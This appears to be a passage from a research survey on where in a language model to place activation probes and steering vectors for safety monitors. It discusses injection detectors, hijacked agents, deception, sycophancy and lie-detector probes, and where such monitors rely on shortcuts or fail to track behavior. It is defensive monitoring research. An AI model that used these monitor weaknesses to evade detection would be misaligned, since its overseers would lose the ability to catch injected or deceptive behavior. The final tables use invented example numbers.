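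How a probe drew its boundary affected how well it transferred. On the three hardest benchmarks, the fitted linear boundary separated safe from unsafe prompts by only 31 percent as much as in training, relative to the spread within each group, compared with 95 percent for the simple averages. A fitted boundary can exploit anything that separates the training prompts, including wording peculiar to one benchmark, while an average is less able to do so. The averages alone reached an AUROC of 0.837 on these benchmarks, against 0.821 for the full method, but caught only 37.5 percent of unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

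All of these labels describe the prompt. Activations at the last prompt token can also reflect that the model is about to refuse, as the section on harmful requests showed. Sim and Park's labels can't distinguish this from recognition of harm.

### Training data and layer

These failures may come from the training data rather than the layer. The strongest support for this comes from prompt-injection probes, because Kale and Vishwanath changed the training examples while keeping the layer and the type of classifier fixed. They added the clean twins and harmless look-alikes described earlier, first separately and then together. The table gives median false-alarm rates across six models in familiar applications.

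| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| With both | 16% | 9% |

Each addition mostly removed the intended shortcut. The same data also reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 81 to 4 percent for a classifier that counted words in the latest tool result and had no access to the model. Since that classifier has no layers, a badly chosen layer can't explain its original errors.

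Other results suggest that activations contain more than vocabulary. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested probes for harmful requests on labels from an outside source. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-counting classifier. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes still worked on models fine-tuned to use ciphers that replace individual characters, with AUROCs of up to 0.9885. It also found that probes which score text as it arrives overreact to sensitive biological terms. Its remedy is to train the probe to gather evidence from several parts of the text before raising an alarm.

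The reply is therefore largely right about wording, but the layer still matters. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their probes in new applications, the earliest layers transferred worst overall. The middle layer was best in three models and 0.08 below the best layer in Qwen3.5-9B. Better data fixed only part of the problem, since even in familiar applications their improved probes flagged 49 percent of harmless notices written in two attack formats for which the training data had no look-alikes.

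More importantly, clean twins don't separate content from behavior. An attack that the agent obeys differs from its clean twin in both, because the twin contains no injection and the agent reading it isn't hijacked.

### Injections present and injections followed

Whether a detector tracks what the model reads or what it is about to do depends on what its positive label means. TaskTracker (2024) compares activations before and after a model reads outside data to detect an injected task. Attention Tracker (2025) identifies attention heads whose focus shifts to an injected instruction. InstructDetector (2025) and PIShield (2025) classify the internal states of prompts that contain injected instructions. All four are designed to detect whether an injection is present. A shift in attention may well be a step toward obeying the injection, but a label that only marks its presence can't establish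 that.

In computer-use agents, which operate software through its screen, even the presence of a malicious prompt is hard to separate from other changes to the page. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) placed malicious banners on web pages and trained a probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. The probe separated pages with banners from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. It could not reliably tell a malicious banner from one with scrambled text in the same place, font and color, although 20 test cases are too few to rule out a moderate ability to do so. The probe already read six layers at once, so choosing one of them would not have solved the problem. The agent also had no opportunity to obey the banners, because the experiment replayed recorded actions.

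Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, compared attacks that succeeded with attacks that failed. They first computed a direction for whether a model treats a command as an instruction or as data. In one pair of prompts, the model had to either execute "Calculate 24 plus 76" or summarize a note containing those words. Probes trained on such prompts scored 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B, even when the relationship between quotation marks and a command's role was reversed from training. A classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation scored about 0.51.

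The researchers then applied the direction, without retraining, to 96 AgentDojo runs in which the agent was hijacked and 96 in which it resisted. Every run contained an injection, so a detector that only recognized whether an injection was present would score 0.5.

| Study | What the labels distinguish | Layer results |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Injection present or absent | Best depth varies widely between models |
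| Kale and Vishwanath | Injection present or absent, with matched harmless cases | Middle layer best in three of six models |
| Li, Fan and Zhuang | Injection present or absent | Six depths combined |
| Yu and colleagues | Injection followed or resisted | Near chance at layers 4 and 8; 0.817 at layer 12, 0.727 at layers 16 and 20, and 0.835 at layer 24 |

In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the main model Yu and colleagues studied, layers 12 and 24 are at depth fractions of 0.43 and 0.86. Comparing hijacked runs with resisted ones gives much better evidence about behavior than a curve showing how well each layer reveals that an attack is present. The comparison is still not conclusive, because the two groups of runs may also differ in their tasks, their attacks, or what the agent had already done.

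Labeling runs by outcome doesn't guarantee that a comparison separates exposure to an injection from compliance with it. Dong and colleagues describe another 2026 study, by Zhu and colleagues, that classifies agent states as hijacked or aligned, and they object that it doesn't make this separation. If some aligned runs contain no injection, for example, a probe can do well just by detecting whether one is present.

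A detector of malicious prompts can also seem to detect obedience when the two often occur together. In new applications, Qwen3.5-9B obeyed 49 percent of the attacks that Kale and Vishwanath's probe caught and only 8 percent of those it missed. gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B obeyed the attacks that were caught about as often as those that were missed.

A presence detector can be useful even if it doesn't predict behavior. Dong and colleagues used theirs to decide when to insert a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On a difficult set of attacks, this cut how often Qwen3-8B obeyed the injections from 47.2 to 2.9 percent.

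### What a layer sweep can't recover

Let c be 1 when the hostile content is present and b be 1 when the model carries out the unwanted behavior. If b equals c in every example, then at every layer ℓ,

AUROC(ℓ, b) = AUROC(ℓ, c).

The two layer curves are identical, so their peak can't show whether a probe at that layer detects content or intent. Testing more layers doesn't resolve this, because it only adds points to the same curve. If the labels record only c, the sweep selects the layer where content is easiest to read, regardless of b.

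A few exceptions in the data may not be enough to identify the right layer. Suppose the content is present in 95 percent of the cases where the behavior occurs and absent in 95 percent of the cases where it doesn't. A probe that reads only the content, without error, then predicts the behavior with an AUROC of 0.95. A probe on a layer with a real but noisier signal of the behavior might score 0.93, and we would choose the wrong layer. We would find the mistake by testing both probes on a crossed test set, where the content and the behavior vary independently.

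Training a probe on different labels can change what it measures, even at the same layer. Li, Yang and colleagues trained two probes at one layer, one to recognize harmful requests and the other to predict unsafe replies. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the harmful-request probe gave a score of 0.998 and the unsafe-reply probe gave 0.069. Both were right, because the request was harmful and the model refused it.

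Among harmful requests alone, the second probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.973 which ones would get an unsafe reply. No request appeared in both the training and test data, and the researchers had removed item numbers that gave away labels in their earlier experiments. Other language models labeled the replies. The probe may still have learned which topics the model tends to answer, so although the prompt's activations predict whether the reply will be unsafe, the direction the probe reads may not cause the unsafe reply.

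## Where a concept is easiest to read and where changing it changes behavior

A probe can predict unsafe replies from a direction in the model's activations that plays no part in producing them. Researchers can test whether the direction has an effect by steering, which means adding it to the activations and seeing how the output changes. Both probing and steering can be repeated at every layer. The probe-best layer is where a probe classifies the concept most accurately, and the steer-best layer is where steering changes the output most. Researchers often steer at the probe-best layer, assuming that it is also the steer-best layer. If the two differ, anyone placing a monitor has to choose between them.

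### Emotion in three multimodal models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) measured both curves in three models that accept text, audio and images. It used 375 examples of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness, divided equally among text, speech and pictures.

Each linear probe was trained on the residual stream, averaged over each example's tokens, for one kind of input and tested on another. The probe-best layer is the one where probes trained on audio or images best recognized the emotion in text. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, these probes reached an accuracy of about 0.56, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

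To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the mean activation on neutral examples from the mean on emotional ones and removed the two directions along which activations varied most. They scaled the resulting vector to 12 percent of the residual stream's length at the steered layer. The model then continued neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the emotion of the text. The steering effect is the average rise in the probability the classifier assigned to the intended emotion.

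| Model | Layers | Probe-best layer | Steer-best layer | Correlation of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The numbers in parentheses are depth fractions. Wang and colleagues number the layers from 0 and divide each layer's number by the last layer's, so the final layer is at 1.00. The probe-best layers are scattered over most of the network, while the steer-best layers stay between 0.48 and 0.74, a band the researchers call an architectural invariant.

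Three models are too few to support that description. Three depths chosen at random would fall within a band this narrow about one time in six. It is also doubtful that layer 19 is the best layer for steering MiniCPM. Steering the model toward joy at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so layer 19 may just be the highest point of a nearly flat curve.

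The researchers had decided in advance to count the curves as separate if their correlation was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart but the correlation was at least 0.30, so the curves tend to rise together even though they peak at different layers.

The two measurements also use different tokens. The probes read an emotional input, while steering acts at the end of a neutral prompt and on the words the model generates. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between what the input contains and what the model is about to do, rather than the difference between reading and steering a single representation.

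### What the 26-fold gap compares

In the paper's main result, steering in the middle-to-late layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was about 26 times as effective as steering at the layer where the probe performed best. This figure comes from these tests with joy, each on 30 prompts.

| Layers steered | Rise in the probability of joy | 95% interval | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
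| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

0.549 is about 26 times 0.021, but the two cases differ in the number of steered layers as well as their position. With one layer steered in each case, the ratio is 0.152 to 0.021, or about seven. Even the effect at layer 18 has an interval that includes zero, although a larger test with 20 prompts and five random seeds found a rise of 0.194 there.

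A ratio is a poor summary here because the effect at layer 27 can't be distinguished from zero. If we subtract the effect of a random vector, the single-layer ratio rises from seven to more than 100, because the denominator shrinks to 0.002. The difference in effect between layers 18 and 27, about 13 percentage points, is more stable. The experiment also didn't test one layer with a vector four times as long, so the advantage of steering four layers could come from the larger total amount of steering.

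Layer 27 is the last layer, so a vector added after it passes through no further attention or MLP, only the final rescaling and the unembedding matrix. This makes the weak effect there an extreme case. We can't infer from it how much the best layer for probing, if several layers came after it, would differ from the best layer for steering.

Most of the evidence also concerns joy. The best single-layer effect was 0.079 for anger and 0.040 for sadness. Steering four layers on 150 prompts raised GPT-5.5's score for joy by 0.246, but raised its scores for sadness and anger by only about 0.02 each.

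### The order of events under the logit lens

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to 90 runs of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, each with an emotional prompt. They recorded the first layer at which the word for the emotion ranked among the top 50 tokens. The median was layer 23. The word typically ranked around ten-thousandth through layer 22, then jumped into the top two at layer 23.

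They combined this with the other two measurements to get a sequence:

1. Steering has its greatest effect at layer 19.
2. Probe accuracy reaches 95 percent of its maximum at layer 20.
3. The emotion word becomes readable as a token at layer 23.

On their account, steering works at layer 19 because the representation of the emotion is stable enough by then and the model has not yet used it to choose a word. By layer 27 the model has chosen the word, so steering is too late to change it.

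The first two steps are too close together to tell which comes first. The paper places the steering peak at layer 18, 19 or 20, depending on the steering strength and the analysis. The researchers had predicted that the peak would be within four layers of where the token appears. Layer 19 just meets that condition, and layer 18 would not. The account also covers only a single token, while the steering experiment measured up to 80 tokens of text. Each new token passes through every layer again, so committing to one word doesn't determine the emotion of the rest.

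For a monitor, the second step matters more than the distance between the peaks. A probe at layer 20 already reaches 95 percent of the accuracy of one at layer 27, so a builder could read emotion at the layer where steering Qwen works best and lose little accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a formula for the steering effect at layer ℓ:

effect(ℓ) ∝ max(0, accuracy(ℓ) − θ) × max(0, L − ℓ − τ).

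Here L is the last layer. Steering has no effect at a layer whose probe accuracy is below θ or that has τ or fewer layers after it. The researchers' values for Qwen are θ = 0.54 and τ = 0. A layer with an accuracy of 0.56 and seven layers after it would score 0.02 × 7, or 0.14. The last layer would score zero however accurate its probe was.

The formula correctly predicts layer 20 for Qwen and predicts layer 16 for Phi-4, one layer too late. These are weak successes because the researchers fitted two numbers separately for each model to predict one layer. Even with two fitted numbers, the formula places MiniCPM's peak at layer 10, nine layers too early.

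### Detection layers and steering blocks in Llama-3.1-8B

A safety monitor has to detect behavior that is less visible than emotion in generated text, which is easy to score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes (situations where a model's actions could do serious harm) in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They chose one layer for detecting each behavior and a block of five neighboring layers for steering it.

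| Behavior | Detection layer | AUROC at that layer | Steering block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the detection layer comes nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block. For deception, it falls within the steering block, but the choice of layer is nearly arbitrary because probes scored at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. The researchers' rule was to pick the earliest layer with the top score.

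The steering blocks come from a test of the model's judgment. Llama reads a transcript and then a question such as whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. The researchers compute

D = P(YES) − P(NO)

at the last token, and compare its mean on three sets of transcripts: those without the behavior, those with it, and those without it but with steering. The score, called the normalized indirect effect, is

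NIE = (D steered − D without) / (D with − D without).

If D is −0.8 without the behavior, 0.4 with it and −0.2 after steering, the NIE is 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. This means steering moved the model's verdict halfway from "no" to the verdict it gives when the behavior is present. The model generates no text in this test.

In a second test, the model wrote its own replies while the researchers steered the same blocks. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each reply from 1 to 10 for the behavior and for coherence. The table shows selected results for difference-of-means vectors. Steering at a strength of 1 moves the average example without the behavior to the average example with it.

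| Test | Strength | NIE | Behavior rating, before and after | Coherence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, prompts like the training data | 2 | 1.57 | 4.08 → 7.54 | 3.42 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 2 | 1.34 | 1.67 → 2.38 | 3.92 |
| Deception, role-playing | 2 | 0.35 | 6.71 → 6.71 | 4.12 |
| Sycophancy, prompts like the training data | 1 | −0.53 | 1.08 → 9.71 | 2.88 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 1 | −0.92 | 1.04 → 9.42 | 4.17 |

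In the real conversations, steering moved the model's verdict by more than the full difference between low and high stakes, yet its replies barely changed. Behavior ratings also stayed nearly flat in most of the other tests. The clearest exception was high stakes on familiar prompts, where sycophancy rose sharply at a strength of 1. However, the replies also became much less coherent, and the model's verdict moved in the opposite direction. At a strength of 2, the sycophancy rating fell back to 1.00, and coherence also fell.

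A block that is causal in Bajwa and Poesio's test may therefore affect only how the model reads a transcript. The test's design may also explain why two of the blocks are so early. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript's tokens and measured the verdict at the end of a later question. Attention has to carry the change from the transcript to the end of the question, so steering after the layers that copy the information would be too late to affect the verdict. In the same model, a user's opinion begins to reach the last token at about layer 12.

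The block that most changes what the model writes remains unknown, because the researchers chose every block by its NIE and did not search for the one with the largest effect on replies. They conclude that monitors should target perception and interventions should target behavior. Monitoring perception is reasonable for detecting hostile input, but detecting misbehavior also requires evidence about behavior.

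The best direction for reading a concept can also differ from the best one for steering at the same depth. On unfamiliar examples of deception and high stakes, logistic regression with scores averaged over tokens detected best overall, while steering with the difference of means moved the model's verdict most. On one set of lies, steering with the logistic regression direction moved the verdict slightly the wrong way. For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token detected best, and a probe that learns which tokens to weight gave the best steering direction. Bajwa and Poesio suggest this is because the replies in their sycophancy data differ mainly in the final word.

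### Input features and output features

A sparse autoencoder also separates reading from writing. It is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has one vector that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the stream. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models by how closely they relate to the model's input and to its output.

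Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens, which the researchers obtain by applying the logit lens to the vector that the feature adds. For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and take the token in each sentence where it is most active:

input score = share of those tokens that appear in the list.

If 82 of 100 tokens are in the list, the score is 0.82. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without amplifying the feature. In each run they find the listed token that the model ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

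P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p,

output score = P with amplification − P without it.

If the best listed token has a probability near zero before amplification and ranks first with a probability of 0.6 afterwards, the output score is about 0.6.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma, most active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering moderately with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

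Across 100 random features per layer, input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. From about 50 to 66 percent of the depth, both scores were low.

This pattern supports the broad idea that models process input early and output late, but only for features tied to particular tokens, because both scores depend on the logit lens. A feature for an agent's decision to follow an injected instruction might activate on many different words and lead to a bank transfer in one task and a deleted file in another, so it would probably score near zero on both. The middle layers, where both scores are low, could therefore contain the abstract states that a monitor most needs. These layers also overlap with the depths where Wang and colleagues found steering most effective, so a layer can be good for steering even if few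 of its features directly promote a word.

Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, which combines scores for introducing a concept, fluency and following instructions, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to earlier published scores, not their own unfiltered run. Because the filter helped within each layer, the choice of feature matters as well as depth.

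*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared written descriptions of what activates a feature and what it promotes, instead of comparing token lists. Among 215 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B that had good descriptions of both, the two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3 percent. For another 63.7 percent, the meanings differed but were related, as with a feature that responded to tourism and promoted "Malibu" and "Kauai". The researchers could not establish a connection for the remaining 7 percent.

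A label based on the texts that activate a feature therefore often fails to describe the feature's effect. Liu and colleagues got better steering results when they chose features using both descriptions than when they used the output-score filter. For a monitor, this mismatch means that a feature that detects hostile text might make the model more likely to refuse, obey or discuss it.

### Models without a clear gap

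The layer where a probe reads a concept best is sometimes also the layer where steering changes behavior most. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) studies diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text over many steps instead of writing them from left to right. Two of these models, MDLM and SEDD, have the same 12-layer architecture and training text but different training objectives. The researchers steered sentiment at three layers at a time and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the two extremes of steering.

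| Layers steered | MDLM | SEDD |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 74.2 points | 38.8 points |
| 8–10 | 62.1 points | 90.8 points |

Probes on MDLM were most accurate at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7 and weakened at later layers. In SEDD, both probing and steering worked better at later layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gap between the best layers for probing and steering depends on the training objective, not the architecture. Two small models are limited evidence for such a general claim, but they are enough to show that a model doesn't have to have this gap.

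When a probe is about equally accurate at many layers, the distance between the probe-best and steer-best layers means little. In LLaDA, a 32-layer diffusion model, steering had the largest effect at layer 26, where the probe was only 0.1 points less accurate than the best one, at layer 23. In Dream, a 28-layer diffusion model, sentiment probes scored between 97.6 and 98.2 percent at every tested layer from 13 to the end, with the highest score at layer 17. Accuracy was similarly flat for Llama's deception probes and for most of Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes.

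Erasing a direction can also lead to a different conclusion from adding it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between how models represent text and images, then removed that direction while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, erasing it at layer 5 cut accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on a logic task by 5.6. The effect of erasing the direction peaked at the same layer as the accuracy of a probe for it.

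The layer where erasing the direction had the strongest effect varied widely among the models, from layer 3 in the smallest Qwen3-VL model to layer 27 in Liquid. This range is hard to reconcile with a single causal band of layers for every concept and intervention. Adding the direction didn't reliably improve performance, so a steering curve alone could have missed the layer where erasure had the strongest effect. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model uses how much of the direction is present at each token, which adding a constant amount to every token doesn't reproduce.

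The same study found a direction that a probe could read but the model apparently did not use. In BAGEL, which has separate pathways for understanding and generating images, a probe on the understanding pathway's direction scored 0.73, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

### Steering that fades within a few layers

A steering effect can be strong at the layer where researchers add the vector but disappear before the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate their emotions from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The researchers read the model's activations when it had seen only the story, yet linear probes at layer 9 predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

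The researchers then used a probe's weights as a steering vector. When they added the vector for happiness at layer 8 alone, probes detected more happiness there, but the increase disappeared after a few layers and the model's rating didn't change. When they steered at every layer from 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output.

Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair. They may be right, because Llama's later layers could contain counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues measured. But the probe readings don't prove it. The added vector could remain but be small relative to the growing residual stream, and probes at later layers may measure different directions. Steering eight layers also adds more in total, as it does in the joy experiment.

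The type of vector also mattered, since a difference-of-means vector at a single layer did change the ratings. A probe is trained to predict the label, so its weights may include directions that later layers hardly use. A null result from one probe vector therefore doesn't rule out a layer as a cause. Kompella and Mahajan's harm direction also faded after a single injection, but it caused refusals when they added it at every generated token.

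The outcome in the story experiment is again a judgment, the model's rating of a text, so it doesn't show whether steering would have made the model write or act differently.

### Whether to put a monitor at the steer-best layer

Steering, unlike probe accuracy, shows that later computation responds to a direction, which is a reason to monitor the layer where steering works best. If a state has its effect at layer 19, a monitor that reads it there can raise an alarm before the model has chosen its next word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, only steering showed that the middle layers mattered most for the model's preferences.

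The case against monitoring the steer-best layer is that steering measures how strongly later layers respond to a change, and that response can be greatest before the model has computed a decision. For example, in a version of the email agent, layers 2, 3 and 4 could each add half of the first number (whether an injection is present) to the second (whether to forward the statement). Adding 2 to the first number after layer 1 would then raise the second by 3 in total. The same addition would raise it by 1 after layer 3 and have no effect after layer 4, so layer 1 would be the steer-best layer for this direction.

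Now suppose that layer 3 also copies in the owner's instruction to ignore requests in emails, which subtracts 4 from the second number. With an injection present, the first number is 2, so without the instruction the second ends at 3 and the agent forwards the statement. The instruction lowers the second number to −1, and the agent writes a summary instead. The stream after layer 1 is identical in both cases, so no probe there can tell them apart. After layer 4, a probe can read the decision directly from the second number, but steering along the first no longer has any effect.

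The layer where steering works best probably depends on both how well the steering direction matches something the model uses and how much computation can still act on it. A curve of steering effect by layer can't separate the two on its own. If only the number of remaining layers mattered, steering should work best at the very start, but in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B it had almost no effect through layer 5. Steering also worked best in late layers of SEDD and LLaDA. In MDLM, however, the steering effect shrank with every move toward the output, while probe accuracy hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues explain this by the smaller number of layers left to amplify the change, and Wang and colleagues' formula includes the number of remaining layers for the same reason.

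The layer where steering works best is therefore a good candidate for an early reading but a poor default for predicting the final action. A layer near the end may respond weakly to steering because the next token is already determined by that point, which also makes the layer more useful for predicting that token. When an action takes many tokens, even the last layer reflects only the current step.

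None of these studies tested whether a monitor predicts behavior better at the steer-best layer than at the probe-best layer. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues' detector of hijacked agent runs in Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the same model family as the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The detector did worse at layer 20, the steer-best layer for emotion, than at layers 12 and 24. This doesn't settle the question, because hijacking may have a different steer-best layer from emotion, but it is a reason not to reuse one concept's steering depth for another.

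## A procedure for choosing the layer

The best layer differs between models, concepts and read positions, so a team can't simply copy a published layer number. It can find its own in six steps:

1. Decide whether the alarm is for input content or for behavior.
2. Build a crossed test set, with examples of all four combinations of content and behavior.
3. Fix the read position.
4. Sweep the layers for two curves, one for content with behavior held fixed and one for behavior with content held fixed.
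5. At the most promising layers, change the activations and measure what the model then writes or does.
6. Choose a layer using the training data, then evaluate it once on data of a different kind.

### What the alarm is for

The team can ask whether the alarm should fire when the email agent ignores a planted instruction. If so, the target is content, and if not, it is behavior.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a content alarm that flags conversations, such as requests for medical advice, whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. The label doesn't depend on how the model answers, which suits an alarm that sends risky conversations to a more careful check. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also monitor content, detecting prompts that ask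 for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

Anthropic's production probe, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a single label, harmful or harmless, for the request and reply together. The probe can catch a harmful answer while the model is writing it, but a high score early in the exchange may reflect only the request. A team that needs to distinguish harmful requests from harmful replies should train two probes on separate labels and choose a layer for each.

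### The crossed test set

The team labels content from the input and behavior from what the model actually did. Suppose it runs a model on 1,000 prompts, half of them hostile, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Model misbehaves | Model behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 50 | 450 |

A probe that detects only hostility, without error, scores every hostile prompt 1 and every harmless prompt 0. Its AUROC for misbehavior comes from comparing each prompt that led to misbehavior with each prompt that didn't. In 81 percent of these pairs (0.9 × 0.9), the misbehavior followed a hostile prompt and the other prompt is harmless, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 1 percent the contents are the other way round and the probe is wrong. In the remaining 18 percent both prompts have the same content, and a tie counts as half:

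AUROC = 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.90.

With 50 prompts in each cell, the shares become 25, 50 and 25 percent:

AUROC = 0.25 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.50.

The team can get this balance without discarding 800 prompts. To evaluate a probe, it can calculate the AUROC separately for the hostile and harmless prompts, then average the two. The hostility probe gives every prompt in a group the same score, so it again gets 0.50. In training, the team can weight each prompt from the two small cells nine times as heavily as each of the others, so that hostility no longer predicts behavior.

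Harmless prompts that lead to misbehavior are usually the hardest to find. Two sources are programming tasks that no honest solution can pass and models trained to misbehave on a harmless cue. Hollinsworth and colleagues pressured models to abandon answers the models believed, sampled each prompt up to 16 times, and kept the questions that produced both honest and deceptive answers, which came to 197 to 601 per model. Activations before the reply begins are identical in every run of a prompt, so pairs of honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt can test only probes that read activations after that point.

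An overall score can hide a shortcut even when all the cells are present. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29 percent of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that detects only agreement would get these wrong. The researchers did not score these replies separately and acknowledge that their results may partly measure agreement.

A crossed test can reverse the conclusion about a probe, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. In the original data, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could predict the label from the prompt alone. The researchers then placed both true and false answers after the character prompt. The table gives AUROCs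 for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus questions where the instructions demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 |

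The probes in the last two rows could not rely on the prompt during training, and their accuracy barely dropped. But the researchers inserted the true answers themselves, so the test measures whether a probe can recognize a false statement in context, not whether it can predict that the model will make one.

A crossed set also protects only against the features it crosses. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on three tests that separated truth from likelihood, from the character's beliefs and from obedience to instructions, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

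### The read position

The team should fix the read position before it compares layers. That position depends on when the alarm must fire. To stop an agent's actions, the monitor has to read just before each one. To screen a long document, it has to read the whole document.

The last token is often a poor place to probe for content. McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes consistently did badly, while the best three designs combined scores from every token. How a probe combines the scores also matters. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of the short cyberattack prompts but 99 percent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, where a few harmful tokens hardly change the average. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest, and it missed 3 percent of the long attacks.

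A probe that runs during the reply has a further problem, because the label describes the whole exchange and the harm may come late. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's output z over 16 tokens, then weight the training loss at each token t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ),

where the sum runs over all the tokens and τ is 1. If the outputs at three tokens are −2, −2 and 3, the last token receives about 99 percent of the weight. The probe can therefore treat a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, even when the exchange ends badly.

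### Two curves from one sweep

At each layer, the team trains one probe for content and one for behavior on the weighted examples. It scores the content probe separately among runs with and without misbehavior, and the behavior probe separately among hostile and harmless prompts. The averages are

content curve(ℓ) = ½ [AUROC(content | misbehavior) + AUROC(content | no misbehavior)],

behavior curve(ℓ) = ½ [AUROC(behavior | hostile) + AUROC(behavior | harmless)].

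The next table continues the invented example with a 32-layer model, whose activations are read at the last token before the reply. The "ordinary sweep" column gives the AUROC of a behavior probe that the team trains and tests without balancing. The last column shows the result when the team pushes the activations away from the misbehavior direction at one layer and has the model regenerate its replies. The team does this on the balanced set, where the model normally misbehaves in half of the cases.

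| Layer | Depth fraction | Ordinary sweep | Content curve | Behavior curve | Misbehavior after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 49% |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 46% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 33% |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 27% |
| 24 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 38% |
| 28 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 47% |

The ordinary sweep is nearly flat and peaks at layer 12. That is the right layer for detecting hostile prompts, but a behavior probe there does little better than chance when content is held constant.

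For a behavior alarm, the candidates are layers 20, 24 and 28. With 1,000 prompts, each value on the behavior curve has a standard error of about 0.02, so the data don't clearly separate the three. The steering test can help choose among them. Steering has the largest effect at layer 20, which suggests that the direction there influences the model's behavior and is not just a by-product of it. As a check, a random direction of the same length should have almost no effect, and the replies should stay coherent. The team would choose layer 20. If layer 24 had scored 0.90, it would be better for prediction despite its weaker response to steering, because a decision can be readable at a late layer even when steering there no longer changes it.

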